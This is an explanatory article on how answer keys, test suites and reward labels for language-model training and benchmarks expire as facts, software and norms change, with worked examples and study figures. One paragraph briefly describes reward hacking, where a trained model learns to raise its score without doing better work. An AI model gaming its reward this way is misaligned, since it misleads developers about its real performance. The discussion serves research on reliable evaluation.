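# Verifiers and reward labels that expire as the world changes

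## What does it mean for a verifier or a reward label to expire?

Developers train and test large language models with automatic graders called verifiers. A verifier can be a program, answer key, proof checker or model, and it checks whether a response is correct. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, the verifier's result also determines the response's reward. Most verifiers rely on stored material, such as reference answers, test suites and records of which of two responses someone preferred. That material can be correct when written and wrong a few years later, because facts, software, websites, laws and norms change. The verifier then starts to reject correct responses or accept outdated ones.

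*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAware, a dataset for testing whether models recognise questions that have no answer. The dataset also includes 2,337 answerable questions, one of which is "What is the most populated country in the world?" Its stored answer is "China", so a model that answers "India" is marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study of outdated factual benchmarks, points out that the correct answer in 2025 is India.

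The United Nations press release *India to overtake China as world's most populous country in April 2023* (24 April 2023) projected that India's population would reach 1,425,775,850 by the end of that month and then pass China's, though it called the exact date approximate. Later UN estimates confirm that the crossover came in 2023, according to Our World in Data. SelfAware appeared in May 2023, so its answer was already about a month out of date. The likely reason is that Yin and colleagues took the answerable questions from three older datasets, SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which date from 2016 to 2018. An answer in a 2023 dataset can therefore be five to seven years old.

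### How a stored answer becomes a reward

Barber and Denain describe the basic loop of reinforcement learning in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, for which they interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training tasks. The model makes several attempts at a task. A grader, typically a unit test or a language model with a scoring rubric, scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the strategies behind high-scoring attempts more likely.

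How much more likely depends on the algorithm. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI describes training a reasoning model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same question with one another. Let $\mu$ be the mean reward over all attempts at one question, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of those rewards. An attempt that earns reward $r$ then receives the advantage

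$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and the update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model attempts the population question 16 times, the number of attempts DeepSeek used per question, and answers "India" twelve times and "China" four times. If the answer key still lists "China", the mean reward is 0.25, and each "China" receives an advantage of about +1.7 and each "India" about −0.6. The calculation doesn't account for the label's age, so the update pushes the model towards the outdated answer. If the key is corrected to "India", each "India" receives about +0.6 and each "China" about −1.7.

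DeepSeek's pipeline used most kinds of verifier. For mathematics, a rule compared the model's final answer with a reference answer. For competition programming, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. Neither check works for open-ended requests, so DeepSeek trained a reward model, which learns to score new responses from preference labels (records that one response was preferred to another). Those labels came from DeepSeek-V3 acting as an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade responses. It compared the two responses in each pair four times, in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. A separate safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses marked "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. Reference answers, preferences and safety marks are all reward labels, stored information that determines the reward for a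 response.

Benchmarks and training tasks both need a prompt and an automatic way to mark the response, and the same material often serves both purposes. One startup employee told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Academic researchers also use existing benchmarks as a source of training rewards. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) taught models to use a search engine by rewarding exact matches with the stored answers in the training portions of two question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They then tested the models, again by exact match, on held-out portions of seven benchmarks, including those two. Evidence that benchmark answers expire is therefore relevant to training too, although it does not show that any particular lab trained on expired answers.

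### Expiry defined

Consider a verifier built at time $s$ and used at a later time $t$. Write $V_s(x, y)$ for its verdict on response $y$ to question $x$, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and $C_t(x, y)$ for the verdict that is right at time $t$. The verifier has expired for question $x$ if its verdicts on $x$ were right at time $s$ and there is now some response $y$ for which

$$V_s(x, y) \neq C_t(x, y).$$

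A verifier can expire without changing internally. An answer key that stores "China" performs the same comparison in 2018 and 2025, but the correct answer has changed. The definition also applies to each question separately, so one in fifty of a key's entries can expire while the rest remain sound.

The time $t$ is the date that the question concerns, which is usually but not always the date of use. "China" will always be the right answer to a question about the most populated country in 2015. In Search-R1, the search engine returned passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which also support "China", so the label becomes a problem only if the model should answer for the present. The record date $s$ is when someone last wrote down or checked the answer, and a dataset's publication date can be a poor substitute for it. SelfAware's "China" was already wrong when the dataset was published in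 May 2023, so counting from that date makes the label an error from the start. It is more useful to count from the older source datasets and say that the label expired, because this identifies the cause, which is that nobody rechecked the answer before reusing it.

An expired verifier can produce false negatives, where it rejects a correct response ("India", in the example), and false positives, where it accepts a wrong one ("China"). A replaced fact tends to produce both on the same question. Other changes produce only one. A test suite that calls a function that no longer exists rejects every solution, so its only errors are false negatives. If a developer tightens a safety rule but keeps the old labels, responses that the new rule forbids still count as safe, so the errors are false positives.

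*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, defines two error rates. $\rho^-$ is the probability that the verifier rejects a correct response, and $\rho^+$ is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. On the population question, $\rho^-$ equals 1 because the key rejects every plain correct answer. An average over the whole dataset hides this. A verifier with a false-negative rate of 2% might reject one correct response in fifty at random, or all correct responses to one question in fifty. Expired reference answers produce the second pattern.

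Much writing on verifiable rewards does not consider that a verifier or label can expire. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists factual question answering by database lookup among the domains where a program can check correctness, and the only failure mode it gives is a response that passes without being correct. Lookup in an old database produces that failure, but it also produces false negatives, which the guide leaves out. Gupta and Joshi count wrong reference answers as a source of error, but they do not separate answers that were always wrong from answers that became wrong over time.

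### What changes, and whether anyone notices

Four things can put a verifier out of date. The most familiar is a change in the fact itself, as with India and China.

The software or website that a task depends on can also change. SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes drawn from open-source Python projects, checks each fix by running the project's tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some of those tests could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version. A later release of a language or library can therefore reverse a verdict even if the task, tests and submitted fix stay the same.

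Labels can also expire when rules or norms change. The 106,000 safety labels in *DeepSeek-R1* recorded what one set of guidelines allowed. If the company had then revised the guidelines, every label would have stayed the same until someone revisited it. Similarly, legal answer keys can become outdated when a legislature amends a statute, and preference labels can become outdated when tastes change, though changes in taste are much harder to date.

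Finally, the judge's own knowledge can expire. An LLM judge without a reference answer or a search tool relies on what it learned in training, which covers nothing after its training cutoff. It may therefore mark newer facts as errors. Its labels can also be outdated when they are created, since a preference that an old judge records today may reflect the world of two years ago.

Some of these failures are visible. The environment no longer builds, the test program crashes, or every attempt scores zero. Developers have reason to look for the last of these signs, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts with equal scores. A pass rate of 0% may also mean that the task is impossible, as one founder told Barber and Denain, and several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before they would use a task. A verifier that has broken outright will usually fail that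 screen. (It can still pass for a very hard task if nobody opens the logs.)

Silent failures are harder to catch because the verifier runs normally and returns a plausible but wrong verdict. In the invented example above, a quarter of the attempts still match "China", and a 25% pass rate looks like that of a usefully difficult task. One interviewee wanted a mix with some tasks at 5% and some at 30%. With an up-to-date answer key, the same model would score 75%, and a rule of thumb from the same interviews is to discard a task at around 70%. The expired label would keep a question in use that the model already answers well, and would train the model to answer it worse.

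Reviewers who start from failures will miss outdated responses that a verifier accepts, because these raise the score and few people investigate successes. OpenAI's auditors, for example, examined tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. That is a sensible way to find correct responses that a verifier rejects, but not outdated ones that it accepts.

### Faults that resemble expiry

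A verifier has expired if its verdict on a response was right at an earlier date and is wrong now, even though neither the verifier nor the response has changed. This test distinguishes expiry from similar problems.

Labels that were wrong from the start have not expired. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 expert-screened tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found serious flaws in the tests or task description for 59.4% of those 138. (The audit covered tasks that a strong model kept failing, so this figure overstates the rate for the whole set.) In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. Many valid fixes fail for that reason alone, and they would have failed on the day of release. Disagreements over notation are not cases of expiry either. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, most often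 rejected for their language, formatting or notation.

Leaked test questions stop the score from measuring whether a model can work out the answers, but they don't make the verdicts wrong, since a remembered fix is still a correct fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for certain tasks, which means that they had been trained on those tasks. Leakage can hide expiry, however, because a model that has memorised an old answer key will pass even the questions where the key is out of date.

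When a benchmark has become too easy, nearly all responses are correct and the verifier marks them correct. An expired verifier marks some correct responses wrong. These false negatives hold an up-to-date model below 100%, so a benchmark can still look unsolved after models have mastered it. OpenAI began its audit because it suspected a problem of this general kind. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset.

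Expiry is most easily confused with a reward model's loss of accuracy as the model being trained changes. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing better work. Reward hacking can happen without any change in the world. In the notation above, $V$ and $C$ stay the same while the trained model shifts towards responses on which they already disagreed.

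The literature uses "stale" for both problems. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) applies it to a frozen judge that agreed less and less with outside raters as the image generator changed during training. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes a learned reward that goes stale, as when people's preferences drift, from one that the trained model exploits. The distinction matters for repair because new samples from the current model will not correct an outdated fact, and correcting that fact will not stop the model from exploiting a flaw in the reward. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to a reference model. According to *Controllable AI*, this limits the model's drift but fixes neither a stale reward nor an exploitable one.

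## How quickly do factual answers go out of date?

Most questions in the popular factual benchmarks have answers that will never change. Jiang and colleagues examined five of these benchmarks in July 2025 and classed only 2% to 20% of the questions in each as time-sensitive. They reported that 24% to 64% of the stored answers to those questions were outdated. Both ends of that range conflict with other figures in the study, which better fit a range of about a quarter to somewhat over a third.

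### How the study found outdated answers

The five benchmarks are TriviaQA (2017), made up of trivia questions; BoolQ (2019), which pairs each yes-or-no question with a Wikipedia passage; Natural Questions (2019), made up of real Google queries; TruthfulQA (2022), whose questions invite popular misconceptions; and SelfAware (2023), the source of the population question.

The researchers first used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to identify questions with verifiable answers that could change over time. The model classified each question three times, and the researchers took the majority result. In a check against human labels for 150 questions, it missed no time-sensitive questions, but about one in six of those it flagged had a stable answer. Including such questions slightly lowers the measured share of outdated answers.

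On 18 and 19 July 2025, the researchers then looked up the current answers. Their program searched Wikipedia first, and GPT-4o-mini extracted an answer from the results. If Wikipedia had too little information, the program split the question into smaller ones and searched Google up to 15 times, stopping once Qwen rated the evidence sufficient. Wikipedia alone provided enough information for only 22% of the questions.

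Finally, eight models answered the questions, and an LLM judge decided whether pairs of answers stated the same fact. The judge was right in 97% of the cases that people checked.

### Three measures, worked on ten questions

Let $N$ be the number of time-sensitive questions in a benchmark. For question $i$, $y_i$ is the answer stored in the key, $y_i^*$ is the current answer found by the search, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's response. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

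The Dataset Drift Score is the share of stored answers that differ from the current ones:

$$\text{DDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_i^*]$$

The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer and the key rejects it:

$$\text{EMR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^* \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i]$$

The Temporal Alignment Gap is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against the key:

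$$\text{TAG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\right)$$

Take an invented benchmark with ten time-sensitive questions, four of which have outdated keys.

| Questions | Stored answer | Model's response | Key accepts it? | Correct today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Still right | Right | Yes | Yes |
| 5–6 | Still right | Wrong | No | No |
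| 7–8 | Outdated | Current answer | No | Yes |
| 9 | Outdated | Same outdated answer | Yes | No |
| 10 | Outdated | Some other wrong answer | No | No |

The drift score is 4/10, or 40%. The misleading rate is 2/10, or 20%, because of questions 7 and 8. The model is right today on six questions, and the key accepts five responses, so the gap is 60% − 50% = +10 percentage points.

The gap is smaller than the misleading rate because question 9 offsets part of it. In general, the gap equals the share of current answers that the key rejects minus the share of outdated answers that it accepts. The study doesn't measure these false positives separately, but their share is the misleading rate minus the gap, here 20% − 10% = 10%.

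All three measures leave out the stable questions. If the invented benchmark had 100 questions in total, only 4% of its key would be outdated, and correcting the key would raise the model's overall score by one point.

### What the study found

The fifth column below multiplies the two before it, which gives the outdated share of each whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions | Time-sensitive | Reported outdated, of time-sensitive | Reported outdated, of all questions | Misleading rate for GPT-4o-mini |
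|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% | 19.9% |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 7,830 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2,475 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% | 22.1% |

Across all eight models, misleading rates ranged from 7.6% to 24.1%, counting only time-sensitive questions. Over a whole benchmark, GPT-4o-mini lost between 0.4 points (TriviaQA) and 4.5 points (TruthfulQA) for answers that were correct in 2025. These losses are small, but they can exceed the difference between two competing models' scores.

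The gap was positive in 70% of the model and benchmark pairs. In the rest, the old answer key inflated the model's score or had no net effect. For example, it inflated the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. The key marked the model's current answers wrong 7.6% of the time and its outdated answers right 20% of the time.

The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions are inconsistent with the reported model results. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions, including 17.1% where the answer key marked that answer wrong. The key and the current answer must therefore agree on the other 60.7%, so at most 39.3% of the key can be outdated, well below the reported drift score of 63.8%. BoolQ's answers are yes or no, so a response matches exactly one of the key and the current answer whenever the two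 differ. This happens on 26% to 30% of the questions for each of the eight models, which gives a tighter estimate of how much of the key is outdated.

The reported figure for Natural Questions, 24.2%, is too low. GPT-4o-mini matched exactly one of the two answers on 35.1% of those questions, so at least that share should be outdated. Errors by the LLM judge might explain part of this difference but are unlikely to explain the one for BoolQ. Both drift scores match Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current answers on the same two benchmarks to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. With the lower estimate, about 4% of all BoolQ answers were outdated, and BoolQ no longer appears to be the benchmark that aged most.

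Retrieval errors add to the uncertainty. Three annotators checked 105 retrieved answers and found 89.5% of them accurate, with only moderate agreement. A wrong search result will usually differ from the key and so count as drift. If errors were random and never matched the key, correcting for them would lower TriviaQA's 37% to about 30% and SelfAware's 28% to about 20%. Errors could also hide drift. The prompt instructed Qwen to accept evidence that was "not the most recent", so a search could stop at an old web page and return an answer that matched an expired key. The drift score also counts keys that were wrong from the start, since nobody checked whether they were correct when written.

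The misleading rates would probably be higher for today's systems than for the models tested. Seven of the eight models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the eighth was GPT-4o-mini, and all came out between July 2023 and September 2024. An outdated answer key can only mark a current answer wrong if the model gives one, and many of these models lacked the information to do so. The misleading rate cannot exceed the drift score, but a model with good search tools should come close to that limit.

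Estimates of how many questions have answers that can change also differ. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) ran a trained classifier on 500 questions from each of six datasets. It classified 18% of the Natural Questions sample and 6% of the TriviaQA sample as changeable, compared with 10% and 2% in the table. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) had human annotators review an open-domain version of Natural Questions, and the annotators judged that about 16.5% of the questions depended on when or where someone asked them. If the higher shares are right and the same fraction of changeable answers has changed, the outdated part of Natural Questions is more than 50% larger than the table implies.

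### When the supporting text is outdated too

BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and those passages date from the same period as the answer key. Jiang and colleagues tested the models with and without them. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B agreed slightly more with current facts than with the key, a gap of +2.7 points. With the passage, the gap fell to −12.2, meaning it agreed more with the key. GPT-4o-mini's gap went from +4.4 to −14.9, and Ministral 8B's from +4.9 to −15.8. Only the gap for Llama 2, the oldest model, changed little.

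This is probably because models tend to rely more on text in the prompt than on what they learned in training. BoolQ also began as a reading comprehension test, so models are supposed to answer from the passage. But the same score can be misleading as a measure of current knowledge, because a model can get credit for repeating an old answer from the passage if the answer key is also old, and the score doesn't show that either is outdated.

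A more controlled experiment supports this explanation. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave models one passage with the current answer and two irrelevant ones, then added an outdated passage. The share of fully correct answers fell from 93% to 81% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 77% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B. The current answer was in the prompt each time, but the models often failed to choose it.

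### Different questions change at different speeds

Some answers change on a schedule. Pletenev and colleagues found "Beijing" stored as the host of the next Winter Olympics and corrected it to "Milan", which itself went out of date after the 2026 Games. Other changes are hard to foresee, such as South Africa replacing Nigeria as Africa's largest economy. Zhang and Choi asked annotators how long the previous answer to each changeable question had held. Many answers had lasted about a year, and a smaller number had lasted much longer.

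Financial answers change far faster. *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark for financial search agents, compared the correct answers to 85 questions on 14 and 16 September 2026 and found that 56 had changed. In a larger set of 109 questions, four of the answers from 14 September were wrong on the 15th and right again on the 16th. An expired label can therefore become valid again without being edited, and a check on a day when it is valid would miss the lapse.

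*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts questions by the expected time until the answer first changes. Its dataset, RecencyQA, has 4,031 questions in twelve classes: within an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks, a month, a few months, a year, a few years, after many years, and never. A question about who is US president falls into one of the slower classes, and one about the chemical symbol for gold falls into "never".

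A second label records whether the answer's rate of change stays the same over time. The answer to "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" changes within hours during the Games but not at all between them. Such questions are labeled non-stationary and make up 28% of the dataset. That share is weak evidence about ordinary benchmarks, because the questions came from datasets about time and from a model asked to write time-sensitive ones.

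The labels are also a model's estimates of future change, not records of actual changes. Llama 3.3 70B classified each question 13 times, and the most frequent class became the label. Three other models voted on whether the speed of change was stable, but if Llama's 13 answers varied, the question counted as non-stationary regardless of the vote. A question that only confused Llama could therefore be grouped with the medal table. On a sample of 240 questions, the majority answer of three human annotators matched the dataset's class 76% of the time and its stability label 78% of the time.

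Six open-weight models then predicted the class from the question alone. The best, Google's Gemma 3 27B with a few worked examples, picked the exact class 52% of the time and was within one class 79% of the time. Models can therefore roughly predict which answers change quickly, which could help decide what to recheck first. They do much worse when the rate of change depends on circumstances. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma two descriptions of circumstances in which the same question belonged to different classes, and it got both right in only 15% of cases.

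Past changes offer another basis for prediction. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used dated records from Wikidata, a public database of facts, on heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. As a baseline, they counted how often each post had changed hands per year before a model's training cutoff. If that rate is $\rho$ and $\Delta t$ years have passed since the cutoff, the score for a change is

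$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho\,\Delta t}$$

A club that had four changes of coach in ten years has $\rho = 0.4$, which gives a score of 0.55 after two years. Given one fact that had changed and one that had not, this method ranked the changed one higher about 74% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on coaches (81%) and worst on company owners (65%). The formula assumes a constant rate of change, so it works for regular turnover but fails on the medal table. It also cannot rank facts with no recorded change, which made up 8% of the set.

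A single event can also change thousands of answers at once, however stable they were before. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units with 3,321. Every postal address lost its district, and most places came under a province with new borders. An answer key about Vietnamese addresses that was almost entirely correct on 30 June could be largely wrong a day later.

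Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested 67 models on the reform and found that at least 20 had learned about it. Fourteen of those 20 still gave the new province alone for at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised the figure to as much as 100%. This complicates the expectation that better-informed models' answers will conflict more often with old answer keys. A model may be able to give the current answer but still default to the old one, which an outdated key would mark correct.

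### Finding changed facts in Wikipedia's history

Wikipedia's edit history shows when text changed. According to *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), half of the opening sentences that editors replaced had lasted 46 days or less. For the data fields in an article's summary box, the median was 3,740 days, or about ten years. These figures measure how long a particular wording lasted, and a fact can outlast many wordings because most edits do not alter it.

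Ouyang and colleagues built their dataset by separating changed facts from changed wording. They compared monthly copies of nearly all Wikipedia articles from June to November 2024 using a diff algorithm, which lists the differences between two versions of a file. This produced 3.7 million pairs of old and new sentences. They then used simple rules to discard about three quarters of the pairs, including spelling corrections, swapped pronouns, common rephrasings, and edits that only added or only removed text.

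A small language model screened the rest. The researchers trained it on about 2,000 hand-labelled pairs and showed it each pair as one merged sentence, with deletions struck through and additions underlined. It classified 96.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 20.9% for an earlier method that treated every difference as a factual change. After this step, 133,973 pairs remained, or 3.6% of the original edits.

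For each surviving pair, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a question that the two sentences answer differently, and a further automatic review removed about a quarter of the questions. The final set has 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and at least one outdated answer. Human reviewers checked 500 of them and found that at least 98% met each quality criterion.

The process runs every month, so it also measures how often a changed answer changes again. In each later month, 2.4% to 4.0% of the questions already collected needed a new answer. At the lower rate, about a quarter of these answers would change again within a year. They probably change faster than most answers, since each question entered the set because its answer had just changed.

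The method has three limitations. Monthly copies miss an answer that changes and changes back within the month, as the four financial answers did within two days. The rule against pure additions also excludes a new fact if an editor adds it without deleting the old one. Finally, the method does not distinguish edits that only correct mistakes from edits that reflect changes in the world.

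## Why do test suites and proof checkers break when their own code has not changed?

A coding task's test suite depends on other software: a language runtime, often dozens of packages, and sometimes an online service. Other people maintain that software and can change or withdraw it at any time, so the tests can break even though the task stores no fact that a news event could make false.

Most of the long-term evidence comes from software defect datasets, built to evaluate tools for finding and repairing bugs. Each entry contains a buggy version of a program, a fixed version, and usually tests that distinguish the two. SWE-bench has the same structure, and *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (Zhu, Furth and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 151 such datasets, cites it as a recent example.

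### How a passing test comes to fail

Suppose a project requires a package with the rule `>1.0.0`, meaning any version above 1.0.0. Last year the package manager, the program that downloads and installs dependencies, installed version 1.4, then the newest. Today it installs 3.0. Version 3.0 renamed a function, so the project crashes when it tries to import the old name, before any test has checked anything. Pinning prevents this by specifying the exact version of every dependency.

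Pinning a dependency to one version doesn't help if the package manager can no longer fetch that version. Its author may have withdrawn it, or the server may have moved to a new address or stopped accepting an old type of connection. Installation then fails before any of the project's own code runs.

Time alone can also break a test. A test that connects to an online service can fail when the server's certificate or the test's access key expires. Other tests have a date written into them. If a test creates a login token valid until 1 January 2026 and expects the program to accept it, the test will start failing after that date. This happens even on a computer with no internet connection and every package pinned, unless someone also holds the clock at an earlier date.

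### Tests that must fail before a fix and pass after it

SWE-bench and many later benchmarks use two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests must fail on the buggy code and pass after the developers' own fix (the reference solution) is applied. Pass-to-pass tests must pass both before and after the fix, which guards against submissions that break something else. A submission counts as correct only if it passes both groups.

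The initial failure is supposed to show that the test detects the bug. But a simple check records only that the test failed, and an import error counts as a failure just as the bug does. Changes in a dependency can therefore affect the same task in several ways:

| What changed | Buggy code | Fixed code | Effect on the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fails because of the bug | Passes | Works as intended |
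| The tests import a name that no longer exists | Import error | Import error | Rejects every correct fix |
| The library now prevents the bug by itself | Passes | Passes | Accepts unchanged code |
| The buggy code calls a removed function, which the reference solution happens to replace | Crashes at that call | Passes | Rewards replacing the call, and may no longer test for the bug |

Rerunning the reference solution exposes the broken import, and rerunning the buggy code shows that the bug has disappeared. Pass rates would also look suspicious, at 0% in the first case and close to 100% in the second. The removed function is harder to notice because the test still fails before the fix and passes after it. To catch it, someone would have to compare today's error message with the original bug report.

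### What happened to five Java datasets

In July 2022, Zhu and Rubio-González reran every stable entry in five datasets of Java bugs (*On the Reproducibility of Software Defect Datasets*, 2023). They counted an entry as reproducible if the fixed version still passed its tests and the buggy version still failed in the way the dataset required.

| Dataset | Entries | Age when rerun | Long-term safeguards | Reproducible |
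|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 864 | Built over 8 years | Own package server, listed system requirements | 96.9% |
| BugSwarm | 1,795 | 32 months | A Docker image for each entry | 69.0% |
| Bears | 251 | 46 months | None beyond its build tool | 54.6% |
| GrowingBugs | 570 | 15 months | Parts of Defects4J's system | 29.8% |
| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | 57 months | None | 26.6% |

The datasets apply different standards. BugSwarm's is the strictest because it also compares the status of the whole build. Under the loosest standard, the share of BugSwarm entries that still work rises to 77.5%. Careful checks at the start gave little protection. Bugs.jar ran each entry ten times and excluded the unstable ones, yet it had the lowest share of entries that still work.

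Failures for the wrong reason were rare by the available measure. Across the five datasets, 2,849 entries met the loosest standard, under which any failure of the buggy version counts. Only 18 of them had the wrong number or names of failing tests. The true number of failures for the wrong reason may be higher, because a test with the right name can still fail with a different error.

Zhu and Rubio-González also reran BugSwarm about every 12 days for 13 months. In that time, 62.6% of the entries broke at least once and 15.3% broke more than once. In a typical rerun, 14 entries were newly broken, but in the worst, 379 were, so a dataset can look stable for weeks and then lose a fifth of its entries at once.

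This happened even though every entry had its own Docker image, a stored copy of an operating system and its installed software. The images reproduced the original build machine, but the scripts inside them still downloaded packages on every run. The researchers wrote ten kinds of patch and applied them 2,948 times. Only 3% of these patches pinned a package whose newest release was incompatible. All the others dealt with downloads that had stopped working:

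- 25% replaced TLS 1.0, an old encryption protocol that servers had stopped accepting.
- 23% removed unofficial Ubuntu package archives that had gone offline. The builds didn't need anything from them, but the failed request stopped the installation.
- 13% pointed to the new address of the packages for Ubuntu 12.04.
- 12% switched links from HTTP to HTTPS after Java's main package repository stopped serving the former.
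- The remaining 24% or so replaced various other dead links.

Another 69 entries failed in the tests themselves, for reasons including an expired access key, a bad certificate and timeouts. The researchers had no general patch for these failures.

Installing the right version of Java was not enough either. Bugs.jar and Bears do not specify a Java version, so the main experiment used Java 8, although 242 of their entries needed Java 7 or older. When Zhu and Rubio-González reran those entries with the older versions, they all still failed because of the same TLS problem.

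One remedy is to store the packages as well as their version numbers. Zhu and Rubio-González did this for the 1,700 BugSwarm entries that worked after patching, which made the average image only 5.1% larger. Over the next eight months, 82% to 87% of these entries worked in each rerun without maintenance. Most of the rest depended on files that had not been stored because the build tool had not downloaded them.

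Only 54% of the 1,700 entries ran at first when disconnected from the internet, which showed how many such hidden dependencies remained. Further repairs raised this to 74%, or 1,257 entries, and at least 95% of those worked on every later rerun. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of isolation, because entries that could not run offline had already been excluded. In 80 of the excluded entries, the tests themselves contacted the internet, so running them offline would require building a substitute for each remote service.

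### Why Defects4J lasted

Defects4J shows that long-term decay is avoidable. In 2022, all 835 of its active entries still worked. Its maintainers had already withdrawn the other 29 of its 864 entries because Java 8 had changed how the programs behaved, and 27 of those 29 failed. Krafczyk and Schmid (2026) found in *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* that the same 835 entries still compiled with the dataset's own tools.

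Its maintainers selected the bugs by hand. They also wrote build and test scripts for each project, according to *BugSwarm* (2019), the paper that introduced that dataset. They list the required versions of Java and other system tools, and they keep the projects' packages on their own server so that a build does not depend on dozens of outside sites. They record the name of every test that should fail and provide a script that checks this. When an entry stops working, they mark it as withdrawn.

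GrowingBugs helps separate the effects of these practices. It uses Defects4J's framework and the same standard of reproducibility, but its creators did not add the packages for its new entries to the server. All 112 Defects4J entries from the JacksonDatabind project worked, compared with 12 of the 39 in GrowingBugs. The missing packages are a plausible cause, but not the only one, since the GrowingBugs entries were mined automatically and not curated by hand.

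The 96.9% figure holds only inside Defects4J's own tools. Krafczyk and Schmid compiled and tested the programs in a separate system, as developers of repair tools commonly do, and at first 244 entries failed to compile. After corrections, 180 of the 835 (21.6%) still failed at least one of their checks. Most of these failures are not signs of age. In 126 entries, some tests gave different results when run alone than when run with the full suite. Another 23 entries were flaky, meaning that their results varied between identical runs, and one of these first failed on the thirteenth run. But 26 entries still would not compile outside the original tools, so moving old tasks into a new training system is likely to lose some.

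### When the library itself moves on

Storing old packages preserves a task as it was, but it does not make the task work with the current version of a library, which developers need to train a model for present-day programming. Ohto, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case in *On the Reproducibility of Quantum Software Defect Datasets*. They repeated the Java study with Bugs4Q, a set of bugs in programs written with Qiskit, IBM's Python library for quantum computing.

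They ran 37 bugs against 21 Qiskit versions, from v0.20.1, which was current when Bugs4Q appeared in May 2022, to v2.3.1, the latest in April 2026. Because quantum programs give partly random results, they ran each buggy and fixed program 30 times and counted a bug as reproducible only if all 30 runs agreed. They used two ways of choosing the surrounding packages and excluded seven setups that would not install, for a total of 77,700 runs.

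With the oldest of these versions, 62.2% of the bugs were reproducible, but with the newest only 16.2% were. The 62.2% figure uses one of the study's stricter standards, which require the program to fail with the right type of error or for the right cause. If any failure counts, the share starts at 75.7% and still ends at 16.2%. Most of the drop came between versions 0.x and 1.0, when Qiskit reorganised much of its interface.

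Ohto and colleagues traced 93.6% of the failures to dependencies. They present this as a match for a figure of 93.9% from the Java study, but that figure is the share of broken BugSwarm entries that patches repaired. The causes in fact differ. In BugSwarm, most patches restored access to a file. In Bugs4Q, the new library installed without trouble, but the task's own code no longer fitted it:

| Cause in Bugs4Q | Share of 543 failures |
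|---|---|
| Code imports a name that Qiskit has moved or removed | 48.1% |
| Code calls a function that Qiskit has removed or changed | 33.9% |
| Qiskit behaves differently inside | 6.1% |
| Random variation in quantum results | 5.1% |
| Qiskit and a related package no longer work together | 4.6% |
| Faulty original test | 1.3% |
| Qiskit prints the same result in a new format | 0.9% |

(A bug that failed on 14 versions counts 14 times, so causes that appeared early and persisted have more weight.)

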